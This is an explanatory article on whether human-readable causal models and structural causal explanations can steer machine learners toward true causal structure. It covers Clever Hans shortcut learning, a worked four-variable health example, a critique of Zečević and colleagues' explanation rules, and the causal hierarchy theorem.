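# Can human-readable causal models guide learning systems toward true causal structure?

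## Spurious correlations, causal models and the idea of guiding a learner

Machine-learning systems learn statistical regularities from examples, and some of these are spurious correlations. A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature and the target being predicted that does not come from the feature causing the target, so it can vanish when conditions change. One proposed remedy is to give the learner, during training, a causal model that a person can read, or explanations derived from such a model. Zečević, Dhami and colleagues (2021) argued in *Structural Causal Interpretation Theorem* that such explanations can guide a learning system toward the true causal structure behind its data. They revised the paper in 2022 as *Causal Explanations of Structural Causal Models*, and later work has tested stronger versions of the idea.

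### Right answers for the wrong reason

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-studied failure in an image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 pictures. The classifier had excellent test accuracy, but a heat map of the pixels behind its decisions showed that for some horse pictures it relied on a source tag, a small line of text in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. Cutting the tag away sharply reduced the classifier's evidence for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari switched the prediction from car to horse.

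A deep neural network tested alongside it relied on the horse and rider, and cutting the tag made almost no difference to its output. But the network also used a shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the picture. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes an earlier finding that VGG16, a widely used image network, uses watermarks of Chinese characters in training pictures to predict the label "carton".

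Such errors are named after Clever Hans, a horse that a mathematics teacher exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, and a commission of thirteen found no trickery. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported experiments in which the horse got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. Hans was watching for a slight release of tension in the questioner's posture at the correct tap.

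Large pretrained networks have the same weakness. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, to tell eight kinds of truck apart. Adding a logo to every picture reduced accuracy modestly, from 85.0% to 80.5%. The problem was worse in their medical example. They merged 2,597 older chest X-rays with 535 from a COVID-19 collection and trained a classifier on features from a medical version of CLIP. Balanced accuracy was 88.6% overall, but the classifier labelled 40% of the negative scans in the COVID-19 collection as positive. The network represented positive scans as similar because they shared text annotations.

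*Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) describes the general pattern. Training minimises the average error on the training data. If a spurious feature z predicts the target y in that data about as well as the whole input does, a function of z alone is a good solution. It stops being one if distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the system meets later, changes how z relates to y. More pictures from the same source would not help, since they would carry the same tags. The learner needs information about which relationships will hold after a shift, and a causal model is one way to express it.

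### A causal model with four variables

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation for how its direct causes and noise produce its value: X := f(direct causes of X, N). The noise term N stands for whatever the model leaves out (*Causal Machine Learning for Healthcare and Precision Medicine*, 2022). The model's causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no cycles.

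Zečević, Dhami and colleagues (2021), in *Interventional Sum-Product Networks*, introduced a small artificial example about personal health. It has four arrows: from age to food habits, from age to health, from food habits to health, and from health to mobility. A follow-up paper, *χSPN* (2024), gives these equations:

- age = a number drawn evenly from 0 to 100
- food habits = ½ × age + noise (mean 10, spread 10)
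- health = 1 − age²/100 + ½ × food habits + noise (mean 40, spread 30)
- mobility = ½ × health + noise (mean 20, spread 10)

Higher numbers are better for the last three, and the scale is arbitrary, so a negative value just means a very low one. Older people in this invented population eat better and are less healthy. Age is a confounder, a common cause of food habits and health that would make them correlate even if neither affected the other. Here, better food habits do improve health, but the confounder hides this effect.

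### Seeing a value and setting it

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, overriding its usual causes. In the model, the chosen value replaces that variable's equation, and every other equation stays the same. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) distinguishes this "hard" intervention from a "soft" one, which only alters the equation or its noise. Keeping the other equations the same assumes that the intervention doesn't change the relationships they describe. If a diet programme also changed how age affects health, the calculation below would be wrong.

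Suppose someone looks up the people whose food habits happen to be 10, then those at 60, and compares their average health. Suppose a programme instead moves everybody to 10, or everybody to 60. With the spreads above read as standard deviations, the equations give:

| Food habits | Average health when this value is seen | Average health when this value is set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 42 | about 13 |
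| 60 | about −1 | about 38 |

In the observed data, people with better food habits have much worse health because they tend to be older. Those with a food habits score of 10 are about 16 years old on average, while those with a score of 60 are about 84. A programme that sets food habits doesn't change anyone's age, so the age term lowers health by the same 33 points in both rows. Raising the score from 10 to 60 this way therefore improves health by 25 points, or half a point for each point of food habits, which matches the equation for health.

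The general rule makes the difference visible. To find the effect of setting food habits to f, one works out health at f separately for each age, then averages over the ages in the whole population:

P(health | set food habits = f) = Σₐ P(health | food habits = f, age = a) × P(age = a)

If we see f rather than set it, the last factor becomes P(age = a | food habits = f), the distribution of ages among people who eat that way by choice. Seeing an age and setting it give the same probabilities, because no arrow points into age.

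A predictor can fail in the same way. If it is trained to estimate health from food habits alone, it will learn the middle column of the table. If the programme then moves everyone to 60, it will still predict about −1 for people whose average is 38. The intervention has caused a distribution shift, and the link the predictor learned no longer holds.

An intervention can target any variable in the graph. Zečević and colleagues imagine a badly designed vaccine that changes people's health at random. Health then no longer depends on age or food habits, but mobility still depends on health, so the vaccine affects mobility too.

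A counterfactual describes what would have happened to a particular individual if something had been different. For example, would a patient named Hans, aged 80, with scores of 60 for food habits, 5 for health and 20 for mobility, be more mobile if he had eaten worse? From these values, the equations give noise terms of 38 for his health and 17.5 for his mobility. If these terms stay fixed and his food habits fall to 20, his health drops to −15 and his mobility to 10, so his diet is not to blame for his condition. This calculation requires the equations and Hans's own record as well as the graph.

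### The doctor's objection

Zečević and colleagues want a system to answer questions about patients like Hans, and to learn from the reply. The system first learns a causal model from patient records. When a doctor asks why Hans's mobility is bad, the system applies fixed rules to that model to compute an answer. The true model would give the answer that his health is bad, mostly because of his age, although his food habits are good.

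A learned model may give a different explanation. When the researchers ran NOTEARS, an algorithm that infers a causal graph from data, on the health example, the resulting explanation attributed Hans's bad health mostly to his *good* food habits. The effect has the sign one gets from observing food habits rather than intervening on them. A doctor can object to this explanation without knowing anything about the algorithm. The system then retrains with a penalty on models whose explanations contradict the doctor's, and the doctor can ask again.

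The loop belongs to explanatory interactive learning, in which a model shows the reasons for its answers and a person corrects both. Teso, Alkan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, trace the approach to systems such as EluciDebug, which sorts email and shows its user the words behind each decision. The user can tell EluciDebug that a colleague's message about baseball is personal, and can also say which words should count for less. For the horse classifier, a comparable correction would be to mark the corner with the tag as irrelevant. Marking something as irrelevant cannot express the doctor's complaint, because food habits are relevant to health and the learned model has their effect backwards.

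Zečević and colleagues argue that a doctor's answers can carry information about the true causal structure. They hypothesize that the causal part of a person's mental model can be written as a structural causal model, and that the person's explanations reveal part of it. People's models differ, and most must be wrong somewhere, but Zečević and colleagues expect that where many models agree, they will often be correct. They concede that nothing guarantees this. It is the weakest step in the argument, since people with the same training can share the same mistake. For the loop to work, however, the doctor only has to be right about the point at issue more often than the learner is.

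### Three aims that are easy to confuse

"Guiding a learner toward true causal structure" can mean recovering the true causal graph of the world. The input is a table of data, in the example with columns for age, food habits, health and mobility, and the output is a set of arrows between these variables. Even four variables allow 543 graphs without cycles. Training fits a graph to the data, perhaps with a penalty for wrong explanations, and testing compares its arrows with those of a graph already known to be right. Because this test requires a known graph, much of the work uses artificial data.

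It can also mean making a predictor rely on causes, which need not produce a graph. The training methods specify what the predictor should ignore, and the test is whether it stays accurate after a shift, such as when the tag is removed or the data come from a different hospital. In the health example, mobility predicts health quite well, but it is an effect of health. If people receive mobility scooters, a predictor that relies on mobility will wrongly predict that their health has improved.

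It can also mean training a network to compute in the way a given causal model does. Suppose a network estimates mobility from age and food habits. In the causal model, these affect mobility through health, and training can push part of the network's internal state to represent health. An interchange intervention tests this by running the network on one input while replacing that part of its internal state with the state it has on another input. With noise at its average, the causal model gives a mobility of 43.5 for a 20-year-old with food habits at 20, and 21 for an 80-year-old with food habits at 50. If the network runs on the 20-year-old's input with the "health" state from the 80-year-old, its output should be 21.

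A method can achieve one of these aims without achieving the others. A classifier can learn to ignore source tags without representing a causal graph. A network that follows a doctor's model step by step will pass the interchange test even if the doctor is mistaken. Zečević and colleagues move between these aims. They motivate their proposal with Clever Hans failures, which are failures of prediction, and suggest that it could improve performance under distribution shift. But their training experiment measures how well a graph learner recovers arrows from ten data points per graph, and it does not test a predictor under distribution shift.

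## How a causal model is turned into an explanation in words

Zečević and colleagues use fixed rules to compute an answer for the doctor, which they call a structural causal explanation (a "structural causal interpretation" in the 2021 version). The rules compare each of Hans's values with the population average and work backwards along the arrows of the causal graph. They use only which arrows exist, whether each effect is positive or negative, and which effect on a variable is the largest.

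### A question as a comparison

In the paper, Hans has an age of 93.8 and scores of 58.8 for food habits, 2.6 for health and 26.2 for mobility. Average mobility in the sample is 35.6, so "Why is Hans's mobility bad?" stands for the comparison 26.2 < 35.6. In general, a why question about a variable assumes that a person's value is below the population mean, or above it, and the question is valid only if that assumption is true. "Why is Hans's mobility good?" is therefore not a valid question. The algorithm determines only whether a value is below or above average, and people choose the word for it, such as "bad" for below-average mobility or "low" for below-average fuel in a car.

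The causal model enters as a causal effect matrix, a table with the size and sign of each direct effect. The *χSPN* equations for the health example give roughly this one:

| Cause | Effect on food habits | Effect on health | Effect on mobility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | +½ | −1 | none |
| Food habits | | +½ | none |
| Health | none | | +½ |

The −1 is a linear approximation, because the equation for health contains age squared. Zečević and colleagues don't need exact figures, only the assumptions that age harms health, the other three effects are positive, and age affects health more strongly than food habits do.

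For each arrow, the algorithm collects five numbers, together called a causal scenario: the effect, the person's values for the cause and the outcome, and the population means of both. Under the equations, the means are about 50 for age, 35 for food habits and 25 for health. Compared with the population, Hans is old, eats well and is in poor health.

### Three rules and a walk through the graph

Three rules convert these numbers into words. The "excitation" rule produces "because" and is meant for a cause that pushed the outcome the way it went. The "inhibition" rule produces "although" and is meant for a cause that pushed the other way. When an outcome has several direct causes, the "preference" rule adds "mostly" to the one with the largest absolute effect. Zečević and colleagues took the first two names from neuroscience, where neurons excite or inhibit each other.

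The algorithm starts at the variable in question and applies the rules to each of its direct causes. It then treats each cause as a new outcome and repeats the step. For every arrow it records a triple with one entry per rule. A 0 means that the rule does not apply, while −1 or 1 means that it applies and, for the first two rules, that the cause is low or high. Hans's record gives:

| Arrow | Effect | Hans's values | Triple | Wording |
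|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health → mobility | positive | health low, mobility low | (−1, 0, 0) | because of bad health |
| Age → health | negative | age high, health low | (1, 0, 1) | mostly because of high age |
| Food habits → health | positive | food habits good, health low | (0, 1, 0) | although food habits are good |

In English, the explanation is that Hans's mobility is bad because his health is bad, and his health is bad mostly because he is old, although he eats well.

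The walk stops at root variables, which have no causes in the graph. It always reaches one because the graph is finite and has no cycles. Age is a root, so the algorithm answers the question "Why is Hans old?" by saying that there is no causal explanation. Age also affects food habits, so the recursion as defined would go on to add that Hans eats well because he is old. An extra condition in the paper's appendix prevents this by letting each cause appear only once in an explanation. If asked directly why Hans's food habits are good, the algorithm does give his age as the reason.

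### Checking the rules on all eight patterns

An effect can be positive or negative, and the cause and the outcome can each lie above or below their means, which makes eight patterns. The obvious way to sort them is to multiply the signs of the effect, the cause's deviation from its mean and the outcome's deviation from its mean. A positive product should give "because" and a negative one "although". For example, high age (+), a negative effect (−) and bad health (−) give a positive product, so the explanation is that health is bad because age is high.

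The rules that Zečević and colleagues printed are different. In the 2021 notation, Y is the cause, X is the outcome, g is the effect of Y on X, and R₁ and R₂ are the relations "<" and ">" in either order:

- "because" if R₁(g, 0) and [R₂(y, mean of Y) or R₁(x, mean of X)]
- "although" if R₁(g, 0) and R₁(y, mean of Y) and R₂(x, mean of X)

For a negative effect, R₁ has to be "<", so the first rule gives "because" whenever the cause is above average *or* the outcome is below average. The table lists all the cases, with age as the cause that harms health and food habits as the cause that improves it. Each code gives the effect, cause and outcome in that order, with 0 for negative or below average and 1 for positive or above average.

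| Code | Example | Printed rules | Product of signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | young, in bad health | because | although |
| 001 | young, in good health | although | because |
| 010 | old, in bad health | because | because |
| 011 | old, in good health | because | although |
| 100 | bad food habits, bad health | because | because |
| 101 | bad food habits, good health | because | although |
| 110 | good food habits, bad health | although | although |
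| 111 | good food habits, good health | because | because |

The two methods disagree in four patterns, and in all four the printed rules give the wrong word. Under these rules, a healthy young person is healthy *although* young, and a healthy old person is healthy *because* old. Three of the four errors concern people in good health. The worked example does not reveal the errors because Hans's three arrows have the codes 100, 010 and 110, where both methods agree. The proof that accompanies the rules correctly shows that each pattern triggers exactly one of "because" and "although", but not that the word is the right one.

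The fault is probably in the formulas, not the software. In one of the paper's tests, DAG-GNN, a graph learner built on neural networks, wrongly inferred that temperature causes altitude. The resulting explanation was that the Matterhorn is high *because of* its low temperature. Temperature falls with altitude, so the learned effect was almost certainly negative. A negative effect with a low cause and a high outcome is coded 001, for which the printed rules require "although" instead of "because of".

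The main text of the 2022 revision has another slip. It makes X the cause and Y the outcome but doesn't change the letters in the rest of the rules to match. Those rules, followed literally, would give Hans's good food habits as the reason for his bad health, which is the error the doctor is supposed to catch.

Rödling and colleagues (2025) rewrote both rules in *Causal Explanations Over Time*. "Because" now applies when the effect is positive and the cause and outcome lie on the same side of their averages, or when the effect is negative and they lie on opposite sides. "Although" covers the remaining cases. The new rules match the product of signs in all eight patterns. They are presented as an adaptation to data over time, but they also fix the original method, so they are the better choice for implementing that method too.

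### What "because" means here

Many accounts of explanation tie "why" to counterfactuals. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, start from the idea that explaining means asking and answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The three rules do not involve such questions. Rödling and colleagues note that the "why" in the method refers to how the questions are framed and is not directly tied to counterfactuals.

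In a linear model, however, the product of signs does have a counterfactual meaning. Suppose we move a cause to its population mean and hold the outcome's other direct causes and its noise fixed. The outcome then moves toward its own mean, and perhaps past it, if the product is positive, and further from its mean if the product is negative. The health equation is not linear, but its effects never change sign, and Hans's record fits the pattern. With an age of 50 and the same food habits, the *χSPN* equations give him a health score of about 66 instead of 2.6. With average food habits at his real age, the score falls to about −9. So "because" is right for his age and "although" for his food habits, but the sentence omits the sizes of these effects, which a doctor would want when choosing a treatment.

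"Mostly" is harder to defend, because the third rule compares only the sizes of the effects, not how far the person is from average. For a 51-year-old in poor health with a food habits score of 5, being a year older than average lowers health by about 1 point, and the bad diet lowers it by about 15. The rule still attaches "mostly" to age, since a year of age has a larger effect than a point of food habits. The result also depends on the units. If the records gave age in months, the effect per unit would shrink to about −0.08, and "mostly" would move to food habits even though nothing about the patient had changed. Multiplying each effect by the person's deviation from average before comparing them would fix both problems.

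### Why any graph learner can be explained, and what that guarantees

The recursion needs a table of data, a valid question and a number for each pair of variables, which can come from any source. Zečević and colleagues therefore conclude that the output of any algorithm that learns a causal graph can be turned into structural causal explanations. The 2021 version of their paper proves this for named algorithms by checking that each one yields a causal effect matrix. NOTEARS, for instance, fits a linear equation to every variable, and the coefficients are the entries of the matrix. CGNN, which fits neural networks to candidate graphs and keeps the best, yields a full causal model that can be reduced to such a matrix. The 2022 version extends the theorem to every graph learner.

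That last step goes too far. Some learners report only whether an arrow exists, as a 0 or a 1. Zečević and colleagues accept that "mostly" then has no basis, since all effects look equally strong. But this output also omits whether each effect is positive or negative. If the algorithm reads every 1 as a positive effect, it produces the explanation that Hans's health is bad *although* he is old and *although* he eats well, which gives no reason for his bad health. Other learners leave some links without a direction, so the recursion cannot determine which end is the cause. The theorem holds in a useful sense for learners that supply directions and signs.

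Even then, it guarantees only that an explanation matches the learned model, which may itself be wrong. Zečević and colleagues used models from several learners to answer the question about Hans's mobility, without tuning the learners' settings. Two of the answers were wrong even though they were faithful to the learned graphs. CGNN's model produced the answer that Hans's mobility is bad because of his good nutrition. DAG-GNN's model produced no causal explanation, because its graph had no arrow into mobility.

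In the Matterhorn example, a linear model with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise can fit altitude and temperature equally well in either direction, so we cannot tell from such data which is the cause. Zečević and colleagues report that changing the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, can reverse the causal arrow that a learner finds. One run may then explain the temperature by the altitude and another the altitude by the temperature, and the theorem covers both.

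*Position* (2026), which treats explainable AI as a causal problem, argues that access to the true causal model is both sufficient and necessary for answering what, how and why questions. On that view, the quality of an explanation depends on first finding the graph, a step the theorem does not address. The theorem helps guide a learner in a more modest way, by turning a matrix of coefficients into a sentence that a doctor can reject, as the feedback loop requires. It does not extend to an ordinary classifier, such as the one that recognised horses by a source tag, because that kind of classifier has no matrix of effects between named variables.

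### Hidden causes, averages and missing rules

The algorithm as defined does not cover hidden confounders, which are missing from the model. Zečević and colleagues illustrate this problem using a well-known comparison of treatments for kidney stones. Overall, 78% of patients recovered after open surgery and 83% after percutaneous nephrolithotomy, which removes the stone through a small puncture. Yet open surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Stone size affects both the choice of treatment and the chance of recovery, so the overall rates make the puncture procedure look better than it is.

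They then explain why a patient with a large stone did not recover after the puncture procedure. They say the patient did not recover because of the large stone, *although* he or she had the procedure. This "although" appears to be a mistake. It would be correct if the procedure improved recovery compared with surgery, as the overall figures suggest. But once stone size is taken into account, the procedure's effect is negative, so the rules give "because" for both the treatment and the stone. The explanation uses the spurious sign from the overall figures, even though the graph includes stone size as a confounder.

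If stone size is missing from the records, a learner has only the overall figures, and the explanation shrinks to "did not recover, although treated". Zečević and colleagues suggest adding "because of an unknown reason" when something outside the model is known to matter. That would warn the reader of a gap but would not correct the sign of the treatment's effect.

Ordinary noise can leave a similar gap. A young person with good food habits can still be ill, since the noise in the health equation has a spread of 30 points. Under the corrected rules, the explanation for this person introduces both known causes with "although" and has no "because" clause.

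An explanation that compares a value with the mean depends on which group the mean is taken from. In the *χSPN* equations, people of Hans's age have an average health score of about −18. His score of 2.6 is low for the population but good for a man of 93, so a geriatrician comparing him with his peers would have to ask why his health is so good. Rödling and colleagues allow other statistics in place of the mean, such as the lowest tenth of the population. This helps when a value just below average hardly needs explaining, but someone still has to choose the group.

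It is also unclear whether three rules are enough. Zečević and colleagues leave a proof of completeness to future work, and there is reason to doubt that one exists for models in general. The causal effect matrix has a single number for each pair of variables, which assumes that every cause adds a separate contribution. If a drug works only when the patient takes it with food, no single number describes the drug's effect, and none of the rules can express that the drug and the food were needed together.

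### Explanations of events over time

A person's mobility this year depends on their mobility last year, but the original algorithm cannot represent this. Rödling and colleagues extended it to variables measured repeatedly, so that a cause and its outcome can come from different time steps. The number of reasons grows quickly with each step back, and a single nested sentence soon becomes unreadable, so their version builds an explanation tree. The variable being explained is the root, its direct causes branch from it, and their causes branch from them. Each explained variable gets its own sentence. A user can limit the depth of the tree and keep only the strongest causes. When the same reasons recur year after year, the algorithm merges them into one statement.

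The first test used 10,000 artificial patient histories of 50 time steps each. Each new value was a weighted sum of the value implied by the current causes (40%) and the previous value (60%), plus a little noise. The algorithm's explanation for Hans's below-average mobility was that it had been low for three years, mostly because it was low the year before and also because his health was poor in the current year. Further sentences explained his health and nutrition. The explanation for nutrition changed along the way. Two years earlier, his nutrition had been good *despite* being poor the year before that. The equations stayed the same throughout, so noise caused the change.

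The test also exposes a weakness in explaining one arrow at a time. In these equations, a year of age directly lowers health by 0.2. It also raises nutrition by 0.5, and each point of nutrition raises health by 0.6, which adds 0.3 to health. Overall, older patients are therefore slightly healthier. Yet the explanation for Hans's bad health lists his high age as a cause and his good nutrition as a countervailing factor. Each statement is correct for its own arrow, but a reader would conclude that Hans would be healthier if he were younger, when according to the equations he would be slightly less healthy.

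The second test was to explain the behaviour of a player in a simple grid game modelled on CoinRun, a video game that researchers use to train AI agents. The player loses a point every second until reaching the goal. Hitting an enemy earns 9 points if the player has first collected a power-up, and otherwise ends the game. Rödling and colleagues programmed a "Killer" player to fetch the power-up, attack the enemy and then head for the goal, with occasional lapses. They recorded 500 games and used three methods to learn a separate causal graph from them for each phase of play. Averages mean little for such a player, so in this test a question is valid if the event it refers to is actually happening. They also added explanations based on an action's effects on the next time step.

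The player is programmed to attack the enemy once the power-up is gone, so the answers can be checked against that rule. When the question was why the player was targeting the enemy, the answers from two of the three learned models included this reason, but they attached "mostly" to the fact that the player had already been targeting the enemy a moment before, which is accurate but tells the reader almost nothing. The answer from the third model, learned with a method called VARLiNGAM, left out the power-up. This model also listed a higher chance that a power-up exists as a future effect of hitting the enemy, though nothing in the described rules of the game would produce that effect. Rödling and colleagues assume for the demonstration that the learned graphs are causal.

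Rödling and colleagues also compared their method with two others on 100 artificial patients with below-average mobility, in what they call a "very asymmetric comparison". LEWIS estimates how likely a change in one variable is to reverse a prediction, and for several patients its scores were near zero for every variable. Causal Shapley values divide a prediction among the variables, taking their causal order into account. They gave the most weight to the previous year's mobility and ranked the previous year's health above the current year's. LEWIS is not designed to distinguish direct from indirect effects. Causal Shapley values can quantify the two differently, but Rödling and colleagues found that focusing on direct effects alone took considerable extra analysis. Both methods explain a trained classifier's predictions, whereas the tree describes a causal graph supplied in advance. The comparison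 shows a difference in format, but it did not measure whether people understood the tree's sentences better or drew more accurate conclusions from them.

Zečević, Dhami and Kersting (2026) rename the method in *Causal Articulation Theory (CAT)* and combine its static and temporal versions. They offer it as an alternative to explanations written by large language models, which they criticise as fluent but unfaithful to the process that generated the data. They develop the theory first for static linear models, then relax those assumptions to cover time and the actions of agents.

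## What an explanation tells a learner that data cannot

A doctor's explanation can improve a causal graph learned from patient records only by adding something that the records lack or that the learner failed to extract from them. The records often don't determine the direction of an arrow in the graph, however many patients they cover.

### Opposite arrows, identical data

Suppose X follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and X causes Y:

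Y := 0.8X + N, where N is normal noise with mean 0 and variance 0.36

The variance of Y is then 0.8² + 0.36 = 1, and the covariance of X and Y is 0.8. In the model with the arrow reversed, Y follows the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and X := 0.8Y + M, where M is normal noise with variance 0.36. Both variances are again 1 and the covariance is again 0.8. Means, variances and covariances determine a joint normal distribution completely, so the two models generate the same data with the same probabilities, and more observations would not favour either one.

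A third model fits equally well. In it, a hidden variable U with variance 1 causes both X and Y. Each equals about 0.894 × U plus its own noise of variance 0.2, and there is no arrow between them. In all three models, people who see that X is 2 should expect Y to be 1.6 on average. The models differ only when somebody intervenes:

| Model | Average Y when X is set to 2 | Average X when Y is set to 2 |
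|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 1.6 | 0 |
| Y causes X | 0 | 1.6 |
| U causes both | 0 | 0 |

The tie between the first two models depends on the bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise. If X and N were spread evenly over fixed ranges, the largest possible Y could only come from the largest possible X, while a middle value of Y could come from many values of X. A learner that modelled X as an effect of Y would find that the spread of its errors changed with Y, a sign that it had the causal direction backwards. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) notes that observation alone identifies every linear model with non-Gaussian noise if there are no hidden common causes.

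*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) mentions another exception, a linear Gaussian model whose noise terms all have the same variance. With two variables, the effect then always has a higher variance than its cause. That doesn't help here, because X and Y both have variance 1. In both exceptions, the learner infers the direction from the data and an assumption about the noise.

### A chain of three variables

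With three variables, independences in the data rule out many graphs. Suppose X, Y and Z are all correlated, but X and Z become independent once Y is known. Of the 25 acyclic graphs on three variables, three imply exactly this pattern: X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z. The pattern rules out X → Y ← Z, the remaining way to orient the same two links, because that graph makes X and Z independent until Y is known.

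*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with yes-or-no variables, relabeled here to match the chain above. In the first model, X is a fair coin flip, Y copies X with error rate a, and Z copies Y with error rate b. In the second, Z is a fair coin flip, Y copies Z with error rate b, and X copies Y with error rate a. Both models produce the same distribution of observations. But if someone sets X to 1, the chance that Z is 1 is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) in the first model, or 82% when both error rates are 10%. In the second model it stays at 50%.

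One structural causal explanation is enough to choose among the three graphs. Suppose all effects are positive and all three values are above average:

| Graph | "Why is Z high?" | "Why is Y high?" |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | because Y is high, because X is high | because X is high |
| X ← Y ← Z | no causal explanation | because Z is high |
| X ← Y → Z | because Y is high | no causal explanation |

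The answer to either question distinguishes all three graphs, but only if it traces the causes back to a variable that has none. If a person stops at "because Y is high", the learner can't tell whether Y has no cause or the person simply saw no need to go on, so both the first and the third graph remain possible.

In larger systems, one explanation supplies a smaller share of the information missing from the data. Emadi describes a tree of yes-or-no variables in which the root is a coin flip and every other variable copies its parent. All the variables always agree, so the data don't show which one copies which. There are 64 such trees for four variables and a billion for ten, so identifying the right tree for ten variables takes about 30 bits of information that the data lack. Setting a variable to 0 would reveal its descendants, since they would all become 0 too. A full explanation of one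 variable reveals only the path from it back to the root.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: seeing (observations), doing (interventions) and imagining (counterfactuals). Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for almost any structural causal model, complete knowledge at one level leaves some questions at a higher level open. They call this result the causal hierarchy theorem. "Almost any" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception.

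For every causal model, another produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. If the variables in the first model depend on one another, one can build the second by making a single hidden variable the cause of them all, as U was for X and Y. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies a version of this problem without randomness, in which models that fit the same individual history still disagree about an intervention.

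Similarly, experiments can leave open what would have happened if a patient had been treated differently. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, one fair coin flip determines whether a patient gets a treatment, another determines whether the patient survives, and the treatment does nothing. In a rival model, heads on the second coin saves treated patients and tails saves untreated ones. Half of each group survives in both models, so even a perfect randomised trial can't distinguish them. Yet a patient who took the treatment and died would have died without it in the first model, but would have lived without it in the second.

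Causal inference is still possible because the theorem concerns what follows from data alone, and researchers routinely add outside information. Bareinboim (2025) describes causal inference as taking three inputs: a question, data, and a model that encodes assumptions about how the data arose, usually a causal diagram. The outside information can also be an experimental result or an assumption about noise like the ones above.

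Emadi calculated how much some of these assumptions help. If the noise terms are independent and every combination of values has some chance of occurring, the graph and the observed distribution are enough to compute the result of any intervention. If the graph is unknown, one can assume faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel. In the worst case, the number of missing bits still grows slightly faster than the number of variables. If there may be hidden common causes, bits can be missing even when the graph is known.

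A doctor's explanation is outside information because it contains claims about causal arrows that the doctor did not get from the learner's table. Doctors have seen patients change their diets, and they know that diet doesn't affect a patient's date of birth. An explanation computed from a graph learned from the same table has no such source. It may help a person find a mistake, but it gives the learner no new information.

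When an explanation supplies information that the data lack, the learner cannot check that information against the data. Ibeling and Icard proved that no statistical test can verify assumptions strong enough to support causal conclusions in general. If a doctor wrongly insists that Y causes X in the two-variable example, no number of further observations will reveal the error. The learner can check a claim only if it changes the predicted observations. For example, if food habits affect mobility directly, without going through health, then people with equal health but different diets should differ in mobility.

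### What the explanation about Hans settles

The correct explanation of Hans's bad mobility contains arrows from age to health, from food habits to health, and from health to mobility. Of the 543 acyclic graphs on four variables, 12 include all three arrows. These 12 graphs differ in whether age or food habits also affect mobility directly, and in whether an arrow connects age and food habits and which way it points.

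Patient records narrow the choice through independences between variables. In the true graph, mobility is independent of age and food habits once health is known. Assuming faithfulness, a learner that uses only such independences can reduce the 543 graphs to 8. These all link the same pairs of variables and differ only in arrow direction. Only two contain the three arrows in the explanation, so the records and the explanation together leave fewer candidates than either does alone.

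The two remaining graphs differ in whether age affects food habits or food habits affect age. If age affects food habits, a diet programme that moves everyone's score from 10 to 60 raises average health by 25 points. If food habits affected age, nothing would confound diet and health, so the observed averages would show the programme's effect, and average health would fall by about 43 points. A person knows at once which graph is right, but the learner needs one more explanation, that Hans eats well because he is old.

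These counts treat anything the doctor left out as unknown. If the algorithm computed the explanation from a complete model in the doctor's head, the lack of a direct arrow from age to mobility would also be informative. Only three graphs would then fit the explanation, even without the records. But in conversation, people leave out causes that seem obvious or unimportant, so it is safer for the learner not to infer that an omitted cause is absent.

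The explanation also fixes the signs of three effects, which the learner can recover by combining the wording with Hans's record. His age is high and his health is low, and the explanation connects them with "because", so age must harm health. His food habits are good but his health is low, and the explanation connects them with "although", so good food habits must improve health. His health and mobility are both low, and the explanation connects them with "because", so better health must improve mobility. The learner can recover all three signs using the rules as Rödling and colleagues corrected them, but cannot recover the third using the rules as first printed.

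Finally, "mostly" ranks the effect of a year of age above that of a point of food habits, without giving the size of either. One doctor might believe that each point of food habits adds half a point of health, and another that it adds a fiftieth of a point. Both would give the same explanation for Hans, but the first would expect the diet programme to add 25 points of health and the second only 1. The explanation also does not specify the shape of each function, the amount of noise, or whether a hidden confounder, such as income, affects both diet and health.

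The learner can estimate much of this from the records once it has the arrows and can assume that there are no hidden confounders. For instance, it can compare the health of people of the same age who eat differently. The same comparison would show the sign of the effect and, with enough data, its rank. The explanation therefore supplies directions that independences alone may never reveal, along with signs and rankings that a learner could find for itself but may get wrong when it has few records or unsuitable assumptions. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a penalty based on explanations would let a learner manage with less data, and both kinds of information could contribute to that.

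### Mental models as causal models

All of this assumes that the person explaining has a causal model worth learning from. Zečević and colleagues base that assumption on their hypothesis that mental models are partly structural causal models. In their example, people know that health affects mobility, and that an average car accident reduces mobility more than an average workout improves it. Such knowledge resembles a graph with a strength attached to each arrow.

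If mental models have this form, one can compare them and measure how far two people disagree. Zečević and colleagues use this to support their expectation that beliefs shared by many people will usually be correct.

The hypothesis is partly plausible, because people do hold beliefs about what causes what and can often say which of two causes is stronger. But a structural causal model also requires a function for every variable and a probability distribution for the noise, and few people could state either for their own health. Some ordinary beliefs don't fit an acyclic graph. For example, someone may think that poor health reduces mobility and that moving less worsens health, which would require separate variables for each point in time. The 2022 version acknowledges in a footnote that a mental model is not in general a structural causal model, and claims only that a structural causal model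 can represent parts of a mental model.

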